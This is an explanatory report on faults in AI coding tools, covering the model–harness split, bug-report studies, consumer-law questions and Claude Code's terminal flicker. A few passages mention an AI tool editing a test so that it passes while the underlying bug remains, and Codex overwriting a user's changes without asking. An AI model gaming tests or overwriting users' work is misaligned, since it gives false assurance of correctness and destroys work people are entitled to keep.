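# Defects in AI coding tools and the standards applied to consumer products

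## What AI coding tools are and what counts as a defect in one

An AI coding tool uses a language model to carry out programming requests written in ordinary English, such as "fix the failing test". It searches and reads the project's code, edits files and runs commands, then reports back to the user. The best-known products are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Copilot from GitHub, Gemini CLI from Google, and Cursor, which the company SpaceXSI sells together with its chatbot Grok. They work inside a code editor or in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Individual subscribers pay between $8 and $500 a month.

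AI coding tools sometimes flicker, freeze, or give worse answers after an update, and occasionally they destroy a user's work. In the broad sense, a defect is a failure to do what the seller described or what a buyer may reasonably expect. Courts apply narrower tests. Claude Code appears most often in the public record of such failures because Anthropic keeps an open issue tracker (a public list of reported faults) and publishes incident reports. A product may have more reported faults only because it has more users or makes complaining easier, so the number of reports is poor evidence that one product is worse than another.

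### From a typed request to a changed file

Each of these products combines a language model with a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The harness is the ordinary software around the model: interface, prompts, tool calls, memory and permissions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as what turns a "stateless" model, one that keeps nothing between requests, into a working agent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the software that runs after the user's first prompt, and calls the assembly before that prompt "scaffolding", a distinction that matters little to buyers.

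The distinction between model and harness matters more, partly because different companies may make them. Anthropic and OpenAI make both for their own tools. Cursor's customers can use other companies' models on the higher plans and pay for them separately, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). A bad result there may therefore come from Cursor's harness or the other company's model.

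Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, divide a coding tool into six parts. They based this scheme on the public documentation of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, so it describes the tools' functions rather than their source code. They then used it to locate the faults in more than 3,800 bug reports. An invented example shows how the parts work together. A web shop should take 10% off a basket of $100. A test, a short program that checks other code, fails because the total is $100 instead of $90. The programmer types "fix the failing test".

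The interface receives the request first. It captures the typed words, records which files are open and where the cursor is, and later displays the results. The display can fail. Zhang and colleagues cite a Gemini CLI report in which the tool cut long output short and showed only a count of the missing lines, so a programmer may not see the line of an error message that matters.

Next the harness assembles the prompt and context, combining the request with relevant code, facts about the project, the maker's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It has to do this for every request because the model retains nothing from the last one, as *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains. A team can also write its conventions and test commands in a file named AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the prompt. All of this must fit into the context window,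 the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, so the harness selects and shortens the material, and it may select badly. If the shop's project holds two files that compute discounts and the harness sends the one no longer in use, the model lacks the code it needs.

The harness then calls the model over a network, receives the reply in fragments and parses it. Zhang and colleagues put this communication in the same part as the model's reasoning and planning. A sensible plan would be to run the test, read the discount function, correct it and run the test again. Editing the test to expect $100 would be a poor plan, because the test would pass while the shop kept overcharging its customers.

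To act on a plan, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool, such as file editing, and supplies the details, such as the file's name and the new text. The harness checks the details and passes the call to the code that carries it out. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 34 tools in Gemini CLI, 23 in Codex and, by default, four in the rival OpenHands CLI. Calls can fail at this point. One user found that Codex printed a patch (the text of a proposed change) but never applied it. In the shop, the right correction would appear on the screen, but the file would not change.

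The harness then executes the test command, sometimes inside a sandbox that restricts what the command can access, and records the output for the model. The typical problem at this stage is a hang, in which a program stops making progress without reporting an error. For example, a test that waits for a keypress will never finish, and the tool may hang too.

The sixth part, stored state, is used throughout. It records which files the tool has changed, which errors came up and what remains to do, and it keeps some of this for later sessions. If the programmer closes the tool and it fails to save the session, the corrected file will still be there, but the tool will have no record of why it made the correction or what it had to do next.

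A real job passes through these parts many times. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop that Claude Code and Codex share. The harness builds the context, calls the model, runs any tool call in the reply, collects the result, checks whether the accumulated text has grown too long, and starts again, until a reply contains a final answer instead of a tool call. With one tool call per reply, the discount repair takes five calls to the model: four for the steps of the plan and one for the closing report. An error in one pass can affect the next. If the harness loses half of the test's output on the first pass, the second prompt contains the incomplete output, and the model may give the user a wrong diagnosis even though the fault is in the harness.

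### Five things that users call a bug

People file bug reports about almost anything unwelcome. These reports cover at least five kinds of event, which differ in who could have prevented them.

A coding error in the harness is a bug in the traditional sense. Zhang and colleagues describe a Claude Code user whose tool ran out of memory and crashed on one particular project. The unapplied Codex patch is another example. Such faults tend to recur under the same conditions, so engineers can trace them and fix them in a new version. A new version can also introduce a fault in something that worked before, which programmers call a regression.

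Model mistakes are different because a model's output varies from run to run. A tool that rewrites the test instead of the discount function might well get the same request right on the next attempt. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not treat inaccuracy alone as a bug, but they do treat it as a possible functional fault when a tool goes wrong consistently across prompts with the same meaning. This is a fair rule for sorting reports, since engineers struggle to repair what they cannot reproduce. It suits a buyer less well, because a tool that wrecks a project at random once in a thousand requests would not count as faulty, even though the owner would still have lost the project.

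In a service outage, the maker's servers do not respond, though the harness may run properly and the model may be sound. Anthropic warns on its help page *What is the Max plan?*, "We don't guarantee uninterrupted service." Most buyers of an online service expect an occasional interruption, but it is harder to say how many interruptions such a warning can excuse.

Sometimes the seller changes the product on purpose. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan on 10 September 2026, after heavy demand for a new model. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* that when sales resumed on 30 September, the plan carried about half the previous usage allowance. Existing subscribers kept the old allowance until 30 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. The price did not change. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*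 attributes the lower allowance to "our increasingly efficient models", and the company also argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour usage cap would make up for it. That may be true only for subscribers who use the cheaper models. Either way, the complaint is about what subscribers get for their money, not a malfunction that an engineer could fix.

The last group consists of known limits of the technology. The clearest example is the context window. Anthropic lists windows of up to one million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model. A project larger than the window will not fit into one prompt, however well the harness works.

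Some complaints fit two of these descriptions at once. Suppose the programmer opens a long session with the instruction "never change the tests". Hours later the conversation no longer fits the context window, so the harness compacts it, replacing the older exchanges with a summary. The summary leaves out the instruction, so the next prompt doesn't contain it, and the model edits a test. The user, who sees none of this, will probably report that the model ignored an instruction. The finite window is a known limit, but engineers wrote the code that produced the summary, and Zhang and colleagues list compaction that removes critical information among the root causes of the bugs they studied. It seems right to hold the maker responsible for the summary, though not for the window, because the harness could keep standing instructions apart from the conversation and send them with every prompt,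 much as it can with an AGENTS.md file.

A coding error in the harness will nearly always count as a defect in the broad sense. Whether anything else counts depends largely on what the seller said. A limit is a defect if the advertising implied that it did not exist, but a feature of the product if the seller explained it before the sale.

### Three legal questions, and who is asking

Three legal questions apply to these events, whatever their technical cause, and one incident can raise all three. The first is whether the product was of the promised quality. If the tool keeps printing patches without applying them, the buyer may want a repair or some money back. The second is whether the product caused damage. If the tool deletes the shop's order records, a $20 refund won't make up for the loss, and the owner will ask who pays for it. The third is whether the product was truthfully advertised.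 If the seller promised a certain amount of use, or a reliability that the tool never had, the buyer has a complaint even when the software runs as its engineers intended, and a regulator may pursue it too.

The answers depend on the buyer, because consumers, roughly people who buy for private purposes, usually have the strongest quality rights. Individuals pay the following monthly prices in US dollars.

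| Tool | Without payment | Paid plans for individuals | Prices as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Not included | Pro 20 (17 if paid yearly), Max 100, Ultra 200 | November 2026 |
| Codex | Limited use | Go 8, Plus 20; Pro at 100, 200 or 500 | May 2026 (Go, Plus); September 2026 (Pro) |
| Copilot | Limited use | Pro 10, Pro+ 39, Max 100 | July 2026 |
| Cursor, in a bundle with Grok and X | Limited use | Plus 8, Premium 30, and up to 200 for Ultra | October 2026 |

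The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. Until the end of October 2026, Max was called "Max 5x" and Ultra "Max 20x" (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*), and older complaints use those names. The prices of the two cheaper Codex plans come from OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. Cursor's top price comes from GadgetBond's *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan* (2026). People who already subscribed to Cursor alone may keep their old plan.

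Subscribers pay for a usage allowance. Since 1 June, GitHub has billed every Copilot plan by the "AI credits" consumed, and the $10 plan includes 1,500 credits a month (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI set usage limits that a large project exhausts faster than a small one. Usage counts whether or not the tool completes the task, so a tool that fails three times before it succeeds can draw on the allowance four times. A defect that seems only to waste time may therefore also cost the user money.

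Businesses buy AI coding tools on different terms from individual consumers. Anthropic directs organizations to its Team and Enterprise plans, which add central billing and administrative controls. Enterprise also includes audit logs. OpenAI sells Codex to businesses on a pay-as-you-go basis and to large organizations by contract. Copilot Business costs $19 per user a month, according to SAMexpert's June 2026 *GitHub Copilot Licensing Guide*. GitHub calls its free plan unsuitable for enterprises, in part because it lacks indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer. A large firm can negotiate promises like that before it signs, unlike an individual who pays $20 by card.

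Freelancers fall in between, since they generally take the same plans as hobbyists but use them to earn a living. Anthropic describes Max as a plan for "individual consumers", yet it recommends the plan on the same help page for coding, reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which seem like work tasks. The seller's label does not settle whether the law will treat a freelance programmer as a consumer. A hobbyist and a freelancer who pay the same $100 and lose an afternoon to the same fault may therefore have different rights against the company that sold them the tool.

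## What thousands of bug reports show

There are no public failure rates for individual AI coding tools, so researchers have turned to issue trackers. The bug reports there show fairly clearly what kinds of faults users encounter, but they are much weaker evidence of how common those faults are.

Zhang and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of this kind. They examined 3,864 bugs, of which 2,343 came from Claude Code, 1,192 from Codex and 329 from Gemini CLI.

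### Sorting the reports

Zhang and colleagues started with 6,051 issues labeled "bug" and closed by 12 December 2025. They read each one and removed about 36% of them: duplicates, reports about abandoned features, developers' own test entries, and complaints caused by user error.

Two of the researchers made these decisions independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what luck would produce:

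κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two researchers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each sorted at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If both researchers kept 64% of the reports, roughly the share that remained, they would agree on 0.64² + 0.36², or 54%, of the cases by chance. A kappa of 0.82 then means they actually agreed on about 92% of them.

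That is good agreement, but it seems to concern only whether to keep a report. Zhang and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for the bug's cause, which is harder to judge. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) did measure agreement on causes in *When Agents Fail*, a study of bugs in software built around language models. On GitHub issues, their annotators agreed completely about a bug's effect but reached a kappa of only 0.71 on its root cause. The symptom counts for the coding tools are therefore probably more reliable than the counts of causes.

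Zhang and colleagues built their categories from 200 reports for each tool, then applied those categories to the rest. They gave every bug a type, a cause, a symptom and a location in the tool. They worked from the reports, the discussions below them and any code or error logs that users had posted, and did not reproduce the bugs.

Functional bugs, in which a core feature did not work as intended, made up 67.0% of the total. Usability and interface problems accounted for 17.9%, incompatibility with particular systems 7.6%, performance 5.9% and security 1.7%. The security figure depends a good deal on how the bugs are counted. In 3.3% of them the symptom involved security or data, such as an action without authorization, and in 4.1% the cause was related to permissions or security. Many of that 4.1% were cases where the tool only lacked permissions it needed.

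Integration errors, in which the tool and another service fail to work together, were the most common cause, at 21.4%. Typically, a server rejects a request because the tool formatted it incorrectly or a login has expired. Configuration and setup errors followed at 15.9%, including 64 bugs in which faulty documentation led users to set up the tool incorrectly. The model's behavior caused only 10.0%. That share falls to 7.5% without the 96 bugs in which the tool misidentified the available model or subscription, or a content filter interfered.

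A seller therefore cannot blame most of these faults on the unpredictability of language models, because they are the kind engineers have always had to fix. But the seller is not responsible for all of them. Network connections such as proxies and VPNs caused 103 of the integration errors, and third-party services caused another 82.

The most common symptom was failed communication with a server (18.3%), ahead of trouble with the terminal display or keyboard input (14.0%) and commands that did not run properly (12.7%). Flicker and freezing, two familiar complaints, were less common. Zhang and colleagues counted 197 display faults (5.1%), a group that includes flicker, and 216 commands that hung or ran for too long (5.6%).

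These figures did not change between the preprint of March 2026 and the conference version. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues posted with the preprint gives 36.9% for integration and configuration errors combined, while both full texts give 37.3%, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### Different shares for different tools

The study gives its counts separately for each tool. The table uses them to show the percentage of each tool's bugs that had a given cause.

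| Cause | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration with other services | 21.1 | 23.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Configuration and setup | 18.7 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| User interaction and interface | 9.9 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Operating system and environment | 9.9 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Model behavior | 6.8 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| Performance and resource limits | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
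| Running and parsing commands | 7.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Session state and context | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Code and file handling | 6.2 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Permissions and security | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Model behavior caused 6.8% of the Claude Code bugs and 15.4% of the Codex bugs. Problems with the model's output were the symptom in 4.8% of the Claude Code bugs and 11.1% of the Codex bugs, a similar ratio. These figures alone don't show that Codex had the worse model in 2025.

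The numbers don't support that conclusion, because shares have to add up to 100%, so a model looks better when the harness around it is worse. If Anthropic had prevented all 437 configuration bugs in Claude Code, the share due to model behavior would have risen from 6.8% to 8.3% without any change in the model. The same is true of every row of the table. Gemini CLI has the largest share of interface bugs, but perhaps only because its users had fewer problems with other things.

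### Why a share of reports is not a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of uses as well as failures, but issue trackers do not record how many sessions ran without trouble.

Because Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates, each bug counts once, however many people it affected. This is sensible for a study of engineering mistakes but can mislead a buyer, since a display fault on a million screens counts the same as a crash in one person's project. The 5.1% for display faults could therefore be far below their share of the trouble users experience.

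Labelling habits also differ between the trackers. At the time of the study, closed issues with a bug label made up 49% of all issues for Codex, 24% for Claude Code and 8% for Gemini CLI. It seems unlikely that Gemini CLI's users had so many fewer bugs to report, and a second study of two of these trackers supports that doubt. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected open and closed issues up to April 2026 and identified bugs by keywords instead of labels. They found 4,434 for Gemini CLI, where Zhang and colleagues had started from 618, although the tracker had grown by only 59%. Codex had about three times as many bugs as Gemini CLI in the label-based count, but only 1.4 times as many in the keyword-based one.

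Another distortion comes from leaving out open issues. These probably include many of the bugs that are hardest to fix, so a sample without them may contain too many easy ones. Zhang and colleagues still had a good reason to leave them out, because a closed issue is more likely to include an explanation. Islam and colleagues similarly found that replies helped an automated labeller, built on models from 2025, to label forum posts. It matched a human annotator's labels 39.4% of the time when it had only the original post, and 59.3% when it also had the replies.

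A closed issue also does not always mean a fixed bug. *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026) examined Anthropic's tracker on 14 March 2026, when it had about 6,000 open issues, 3,554 of them labelled as bugs, and received some 2,000 new ones each week. Bots accounted for an estimated 49% to 71% of all closures. One bot closed an issue three days after another had marked it as a possible duplicate, unless the person who filed it objected. Another closed issues after 28 days without activity. Claude itself produced the analysis at a user's request, and the estimate is based on labels rather than on a record of who closed each issue. The analysis also describes the tracker three months after Zhang and colleagues took their sample, so the same rules may not have applied to all of their bugs.

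Anthropic's developers have acknowledged one fault in this system. According to a change note in a copy of their code on GitCode, the script ignored comments posted after the warning label appeared, so it closed issues that users were still discussing. The developers of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, also used to close issues after long inactivity, but concluded that this was a poor test. An old issue "might also be a real bug that nobody had revisited", they write in *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues*. With the help of an AI agent that researched the backlog, they cut their open issues from 2,244 to 995 in less than a month in 2026, though this doesn't mean that the product became twice as good.

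Zhang and colleagues suspect that programmers report faults that stop their work, but tolerate or correct poor answers from the model. Their definition of a bug also excludes occasional model mistakes. For both reasons, 10.0% is probably too low an estimate of the model's share of users' trouble.

Raw counts of reports are even less reliable, because many reports never lead to a confirmed bug. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects of many kinds. The people who maintain these projects had confirmed only 25.51% of the reports as valid. Many of the rest never received a clear verdict, so an unconfirmed report was not necessarily wrong.

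AI is also changing who reports bugs and how. Liu and colleagues found signs of AI involvement in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. They cite curl, a widely used data-transfer program, which stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share had recovered to about 16%. A rise in the number of reports may therefore reflect more bugs, more users or more AI-written reports. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reading each report, a check that is missing from a count taken from a tracker's front page.

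The mix of reported bugs also depends on who reports them. Islam and colleagues analyzed 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Most of the people posting were building their own agents with frameworks such as LangChain, not using a finished coding tool. Crashes made up 60.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Hangs made up 0.2% on Stack Overflow and none on GitHub, whereas a command hung or overran in 5.6% of coding-tool bugs. One plausible reason is that a developer whose half-built program crashes has an error message to ask about, while the user of a finished product is more likely to see it stop responding. The two sets of figures come from people at different stages of using the technology, so it would be a mistake to apply one group's figures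 to the other.

### Bugs that only certain replies trigger

Some bugs are hard to attribute to either the model or the harness because they occur only when the two interact. Chen and colleagues call these "agent-reactive" bugs. The model gives a particular reply, the harness handles it badly, and the user sees a failure.

Chen and colleagues looked for such bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They left out Claude Code, saying that products like it lack public code or public records of fixes. From 32,373 issues they selected 3,037 that involved a call to a model and had enough discussion to analyze. Of these, 255 (8.4%) were agent-reactive. The share was 8.5% for Codex and 7.5% for Gemini CLI. Because the researchers considered only well-discussed issues, these percentages do not apply to bugs in general.

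One of the Gemini CLI cases shows why ordinary tests miss this kind of fault. Programmers use Git to save changes to their code, and attach a short message to each change. The model wrote a message that contained backticks, the slanted quotation marks that programmers often put around names in code. The harness passed the message to Git through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell treats text between backticks as a command to run and replaces it with the command's output, so the words in backticks disappeared from the message. If the model had written "Fix `total` in checkout", for example, Git would have saved "Fix in checkout".

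The model's message was good, and the harness would have handled most other messages correctly. A conventional test checks the result of a fixed input. With the message "Fix the discount", it would pass every time, because nothing in that message has a special meaning to the shell. Running the user's original request again might also miss the fault, since the model may leave out the backticks. The test also has to compare the saved message with the intended one, because if it checks only that Git saved something, it will pass even when words are missing. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers keep the exact reply that triggered a failure and replay it in their tests, so that they don't depend on the model to produce it again.

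The most common symptom was a silent error, in which the tool appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. Silent errors made up 108 of the 255 cases, and just over half of the cases in Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, Codex had edited several files of a Java project when the harness compacted the conversation into a summary. The summary left out the edits, so Codex drew up a new plan as though it had just begun, and no error message appeared. Users cannot report failures they do not notice, so bug trackers probably undercount silent errors more than crashes.

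Other cases cost users money more visibly. When one Gemini CLI user asked for an edit, the model tried to replace text that did not exactly match anything in the file, so the edit failed. The model read the file again and made the same mistake, and this could continue until the tool reached its limit or the user closed the session. Each attempt used tokens without producing anything useful. The sample contained 33 such retry loops, 29 of them in the two coding tools.

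Users and developers often disagree about where the fault lies. In 168 of the 255 cases (66%), users complained about the harness or proposed a change to it. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In most of the others, they joined the discussion without settling on where to make the repair. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness check the file's version before editing it. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this, and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

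Such disagreements make the larger study's 10.0% figure for model behavior less certain. Zhang and colleagues had to infer causes largely from discussions like this one, and a careful reader could have attributed the overwritten file to either the model or the missing check. The distinction makes little difference to the person who lost the changes, at least where one company supplies both the model and the tool.

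### Counting failures per thousand sessions

A fair comparison would divide each tool's failures by its use. Suppose one tool has 5,000 failures in 10 million sessions and another has 1,000 in 500,000. The first would look much worse on a public tracker because it has five times as many failures, but it fails only 0.5 times per thousand sessions, compared with 2 for the second.

A session can last two minutes or a whole day, and a long one offers more chances to fail, so it would help to count failures per hour or per thousand tool calls as well as per session. Minor failures such as flicker should be counted separately from serious ones such as deleted files. The figures would also need a version number, since tools that change every few days may get better or worse within a month. A tool may also fail more often because its customers give it harder work, which is a reason to test all the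 tools on the same tasks.

Measuring rare failures requires large samples. If a tool runs 3,000 sessions without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below one in a thousand. A tester would need roughly 4,700 sessions with each of two tools to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that one fails 5 times per thousand sessions and the other 10. An individual reviewer could hardly do this by hand, but a consumer organization or a research group could automate much of it.

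The makers could measure failures more easily than outsiders, because requests to their models pass through their own servers. They could publish rates of crashes, failed requests and hangs for each version. Outsiders would still need to know how the company defined a failure, and preferably be able to check the count. These rates would miss silent errors, so someone would also have to compare what the tool reported with what it had done in a random sample of finished sessions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with recorded runs, tracing failures of command-line coding agents from their onset through their development and any recovery. Such records can reveal failures that no user noticed and that therefore never appear in bug reports.

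## Flicker, scroll jumps and other display faults

Display faults were only a small share of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues classified, but flicker seems to have affected a great many users. The developer Peter Steinberger (steipete) wrote in December 2025 that, apart from Claude Code's effect on how people build software, flicker was the one thing "everybody noticed" about it. He thought it unfair to single out Anthropic, since Cursor's command-line tool and others had the same problem.

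### How a terminal draws

A terminal program appears in a window that belongs to another program, the terminal emulator, such as iTerm2 or the terminal panel in the editor VS Code. As Clifford explains in *Is drawing a monospace terminal display straightforward?*, a coding tool can only send the emulator a stream of characters. Most of these characters are text to print, and the rest form control codes, which are instructions that the emulator carries out, such as "move the cursor up one line" or "erase this line".

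When the window is full, the emulator moves the top line into the scrollback, where the user can scroll up to read it. A program can rewrite any line on the visible screen, but it cannot move the cursor into the scrollback, and in most terminals it can only erase the scrollback entirely. Chris Lloyd, an engineer who works on Claude Code's display, wrote in *Claude Chill* (behnamoh, 2026), a discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News, "There's no way to incrementally update scrollback in a terminal." Another programmer replied that most modern terminals do allow it, but did not say how.

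A terminal program cannot change a line that has scrolled above the window. This hardly matters for a program that prints its output and exits, but a coding tool keeps changing text that it has already printed. Suppose a conversation fills 1,000 lines, the window shows the last 40, and a timer above the window shows how long a test has been running. When the timer changes from 12 to 13 seconds, the tool erases the screen and the scrollback and prints all 1,000 lines again. If the terminal emulator repaints its window before the tool has finished, the user sees an empty window or a blur of old text before the end of the conversation returns.

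Someone who had scrolled up to read line 400 is worse off, because that line disappears with the rest of the scrollback and the emulator may leave the reader at the top of the new text. The same thing happens a second later, when the timer reaches 14. Anthropic's help page *Fullscreen rendering* describes this symptom as a scroll position that "jumps to the top while Claude is working".

Flicker can also occur when nothing has left the screen. *Announcing Toad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a July 2025 explanation by Will McGugan, who was building a rival interface. He said that Anthropic's and Google's tools removed the previous lines and wrote new ones even if only one line had changed, so users were likely to see a half-drawn picture.

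Emulators can hide the half-drawn picture with a feature called synchronized output. The tool sends one code before an update and another after it, and the emulator keeps the old picture on screen until the second code arrives. Lloyd said that this "totally eliminates flickering", but the emulator has to support it, and so does any program between the emulator and the tool, commonly tmux, which splits a terminal into several panes. Anthropic's engineers contributed support to tmux and to VS Code's terminal, but according to Anthropic, tmux releases up to and including the 3.6 series lack it.

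Synchronized output also does not shrink the update. An outside programmer wrote a workaround called claude-chill, which sits between Claude Code and the emulator and passes on only what has changed on the screen. Its documentation, as quoted in FeedBagel's *Claude-chill*, describes updates of 5,000 lines sent to a window that shows 20. The emulator has to process every line, so the user may get a delay instead of a flash.

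### What a full redraw costs

Clifford measured one of his own long conversations with Claude Code. It had used 150,000 tokens but took up only about 53,000 characters on the screen, because the tool hides the model's reasoning and shortens the output of commands. Codes for color and position could double or triple that number. If it tripled, redrawing the whole conversation 60 times a second would mean sending about 9.5 million characters a second. Updating a single changed line might need 80 characters of text and 20 of control codes.

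Full redraw: 53,000 × 3 × 60 ≈ 9.5 million characters per second

One changed line: (80 + 20) × 60 = 6,000 characters per second

The full redraw sends about 1,600 times as much data to produce the same picture. In Clifford's tests, modern emulators accepted 30 to 100 million characters per second, so one copy of the conversation would take them about 2 to 5 milliseconds. He estimates that older emulators run at a tenth of that speed or less. At 3 million characters per second, one copy takes 53 milliseconds, and three more redraws come due in that time. A Linux console without a graphical desktop accepted only about 100,000 characters per second, so one copy would take a second and a half.

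These are the speeds at which the emulators accepted text, not displayed it, and the fastest one stuttered and froze, so the real margin is smaller than it looks. Sixty redraws a second is also a bad case, since it requires something above the window to change in every frame. Clifford says such changes were a frequent cause of Claude Code's flicker in 2025. He works on a competing tool, but his arithmetic is easy to check, and it partly favors Anthropic because it shows that no programming language could have made full redraws fast.

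### Claude Code's changing renderers

Anthropic first built Claude Code's display on Ink, a free library that lets programmers describe a terminal screen with React, a popular tool for building web pages. The program states what the screen should look like, and the library works out how to draw it. Ink also lists Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI among its users. At the time, Ink was poor at small updates. Nouri (2025) complained in *An Emacs mode for a shitty coding agent* that Ink often cleared and redrew the whole screen while Claude Code's output was arriving, causing "crazy strobing".

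Anthropic announced a fix for the flicker more than once. On 8 October 2025 it released a rewritten renderer (the part of a program that draws the screen) for a "buttery smooth UI", according to a copy of its release notes kept by Claude Fast. The flicker continued, and on 17 December Anthropic released version 2.0.72 with the note "Reduced terminal flickering". The team had written this version's renderer from scratch while keeping React. It compared each character position with the previous screen, sent only the differences, and redrew the whole screen only as a last resort. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said this cut flicker by roughly 85%, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Claude Code Uses React to Render its TUI*.

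Steinberger greeted the release with "Hell froze over", but Anthropic withdrew it within days. A commenter in *The Signature Flicker*, a thread by tosh, said the post had "aged like milk". Neither of the two later sets of release notes from December mentions the withdrawal, and in January users complained that they had heard almost nothing since.

Lloyd took responsibility for the silence. He said he had been releasing the renderer gradually since early January and had to solve two performance problems, both of which caused memory pauses that stalled typing. Shihipar said the project began with few tests. The team then generated thousands of random screens, with different widths, lengths and unusual characters, and compared the output of the old and new renderers. This method is good at finding display errors but can easily miss delays in displaying the correct output.

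Anthropic released the renderer to all users on 20 January 2026. Lloyd announced that "only ~1/3 of sessions" still saw at least one flicker. He then explained that this was the share of sessions in which Anthropic recorded the tool sending the command to clear the scrollback at least once, though some readers had taken it to mean that Claude Code flickered a third of the time. Even when the tool sent that command, a user whose terminal had synchronized output would see no flash. Previously, one change above the window could cause thousands of flickers, one in every later frame, whereas now it would cause one or two. The risk was greatest in short windows, because lines scroll out of them sooner.

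The figure therefore probably overstates how many people saw a flash. It also leaves out how often flashes occurred in the affected sessions, so it can't confirm the improvement from thousands to one or two, which rests only on Lloyd's description. It doesn't conflict with the 85% figure, because flashes can become much rarer while many sessions still have one. Both numbers come from the company, and no rival has published anything comparable.

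Some users still had trouble. Behnamoh, who had started the discussion, reported "terrible flicker" in tmux with the latest version and a full-height pane. Lloyd suggested building tmux from its newest source code, which is a lot to ask of a paying customer. A release on 7 February made the view in VS Code's terminal jump to the top again, which Anthropic fixed three days later. On 16 February, Hoppe (2026) was still recommending the workaround to German readers in *claude-chill* as a fix for endless scrolling.

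### The fullscreen mode

In early April 2026, Anthropic offered a different remedy, an optional setting named NO_FLICKER that makes the display take over the whole terminal window. Anthropic's *Week 14* (2026) states that "the flicker on redraw is gone."

This mode uses the alternate screen, a second drawing area that most terminals provide for programs such as the text editor Vim. It is the same size as the window and has no scrollback, so the program can redraw every line in it. Claude Code keeps the conversation in its own memory and draws only the part that fits. A window of 40 lines and 100 columns holds 4,000 characters, so even a complete repaint draws far fewer than the 53,000 characters in Clifford's conversation.

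Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked for feedback on the fullscreen mode, which the company labeled experimental. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), most of Anthropic's internal testers already preferred it, though scrolling felt slightly wrong on some setups. With some exceptions, fullscreen is the default for people who first used Claude Code on or after 6 May 2026. Most earlier users keep the classic display unless they switch, and the tool may offer them fullscreen at up to three launches.

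In November Anthropic still called fullscreen a "research preview" and warned that its behavior might change. Many new subscribers received the preview without choosing it, while older subscribers kept a display with a known fault. Users can still switch to the classic display with one command, which makes the arrangement easier to defend. But a buyer who has never heard of the setting might reasonably assume the preview is the finished product.

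Other display bugs have continued to appear. In June, Anthropic fixed one that scrolled readers to the bottom of the conversation while a reply was arriving. In August, it fixed a rarer one in which the screen stopped updating while the program was still running. The fullscreen mode came more than eight months after McGugan described the flicker, and whether a repair that slow breaches a buyer's rights is a question for consumer law.

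### Was React the mistake?

Lloyd defended the complexity of the January renderer by comparing Claude Code to "a small game engine". For each frame, React builds a scene graph, a tree of the boxes and text on the screen. The program then calculates where each item goes, fills in a grid of characters, compares it with the previous one and turns the differences into control codes. At 60 frames a second, all of this has to fit into about 16 milliseconds, of which roughly 5 are left after React has built the tree.

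Many programmers concluded that React was spending 11 milliseconds on a few boxes of plain text, and found this absurd. They said that Anthropic should have used a simpler library in a faster language, such as Ratatui in Rust or Bubble Tea in Go. One argued that since "Vim doesn't flicker", terminals could not be to blame.

The comparison with Vim is limited because Vim uses the alternate screen. A commenter in another discussion, started by selcuka, said that Vim's method does not work for a program that is meant to preserve the terminal's scrollback. Changing the library may not fix the problem either. OpenCode, a rival coding tool, began with Go and Bubble Tea, but its developers abandoned them because of "performance and capability issues" and wrote their own framework.

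Anthropic had deliberately kept the scrollback. Shihipar compared an alternate-screen tool to a website that handles its own text rendering, mouse movement and menus, and so no longer feels like part of the browser. "We value this native experience a lot", he wrote in a comment that steipete quotes. He added that Anthropic might try the alternate screen one day, but that its bar was "quite high". Anthropic released the fullscreen mode less than four months later.

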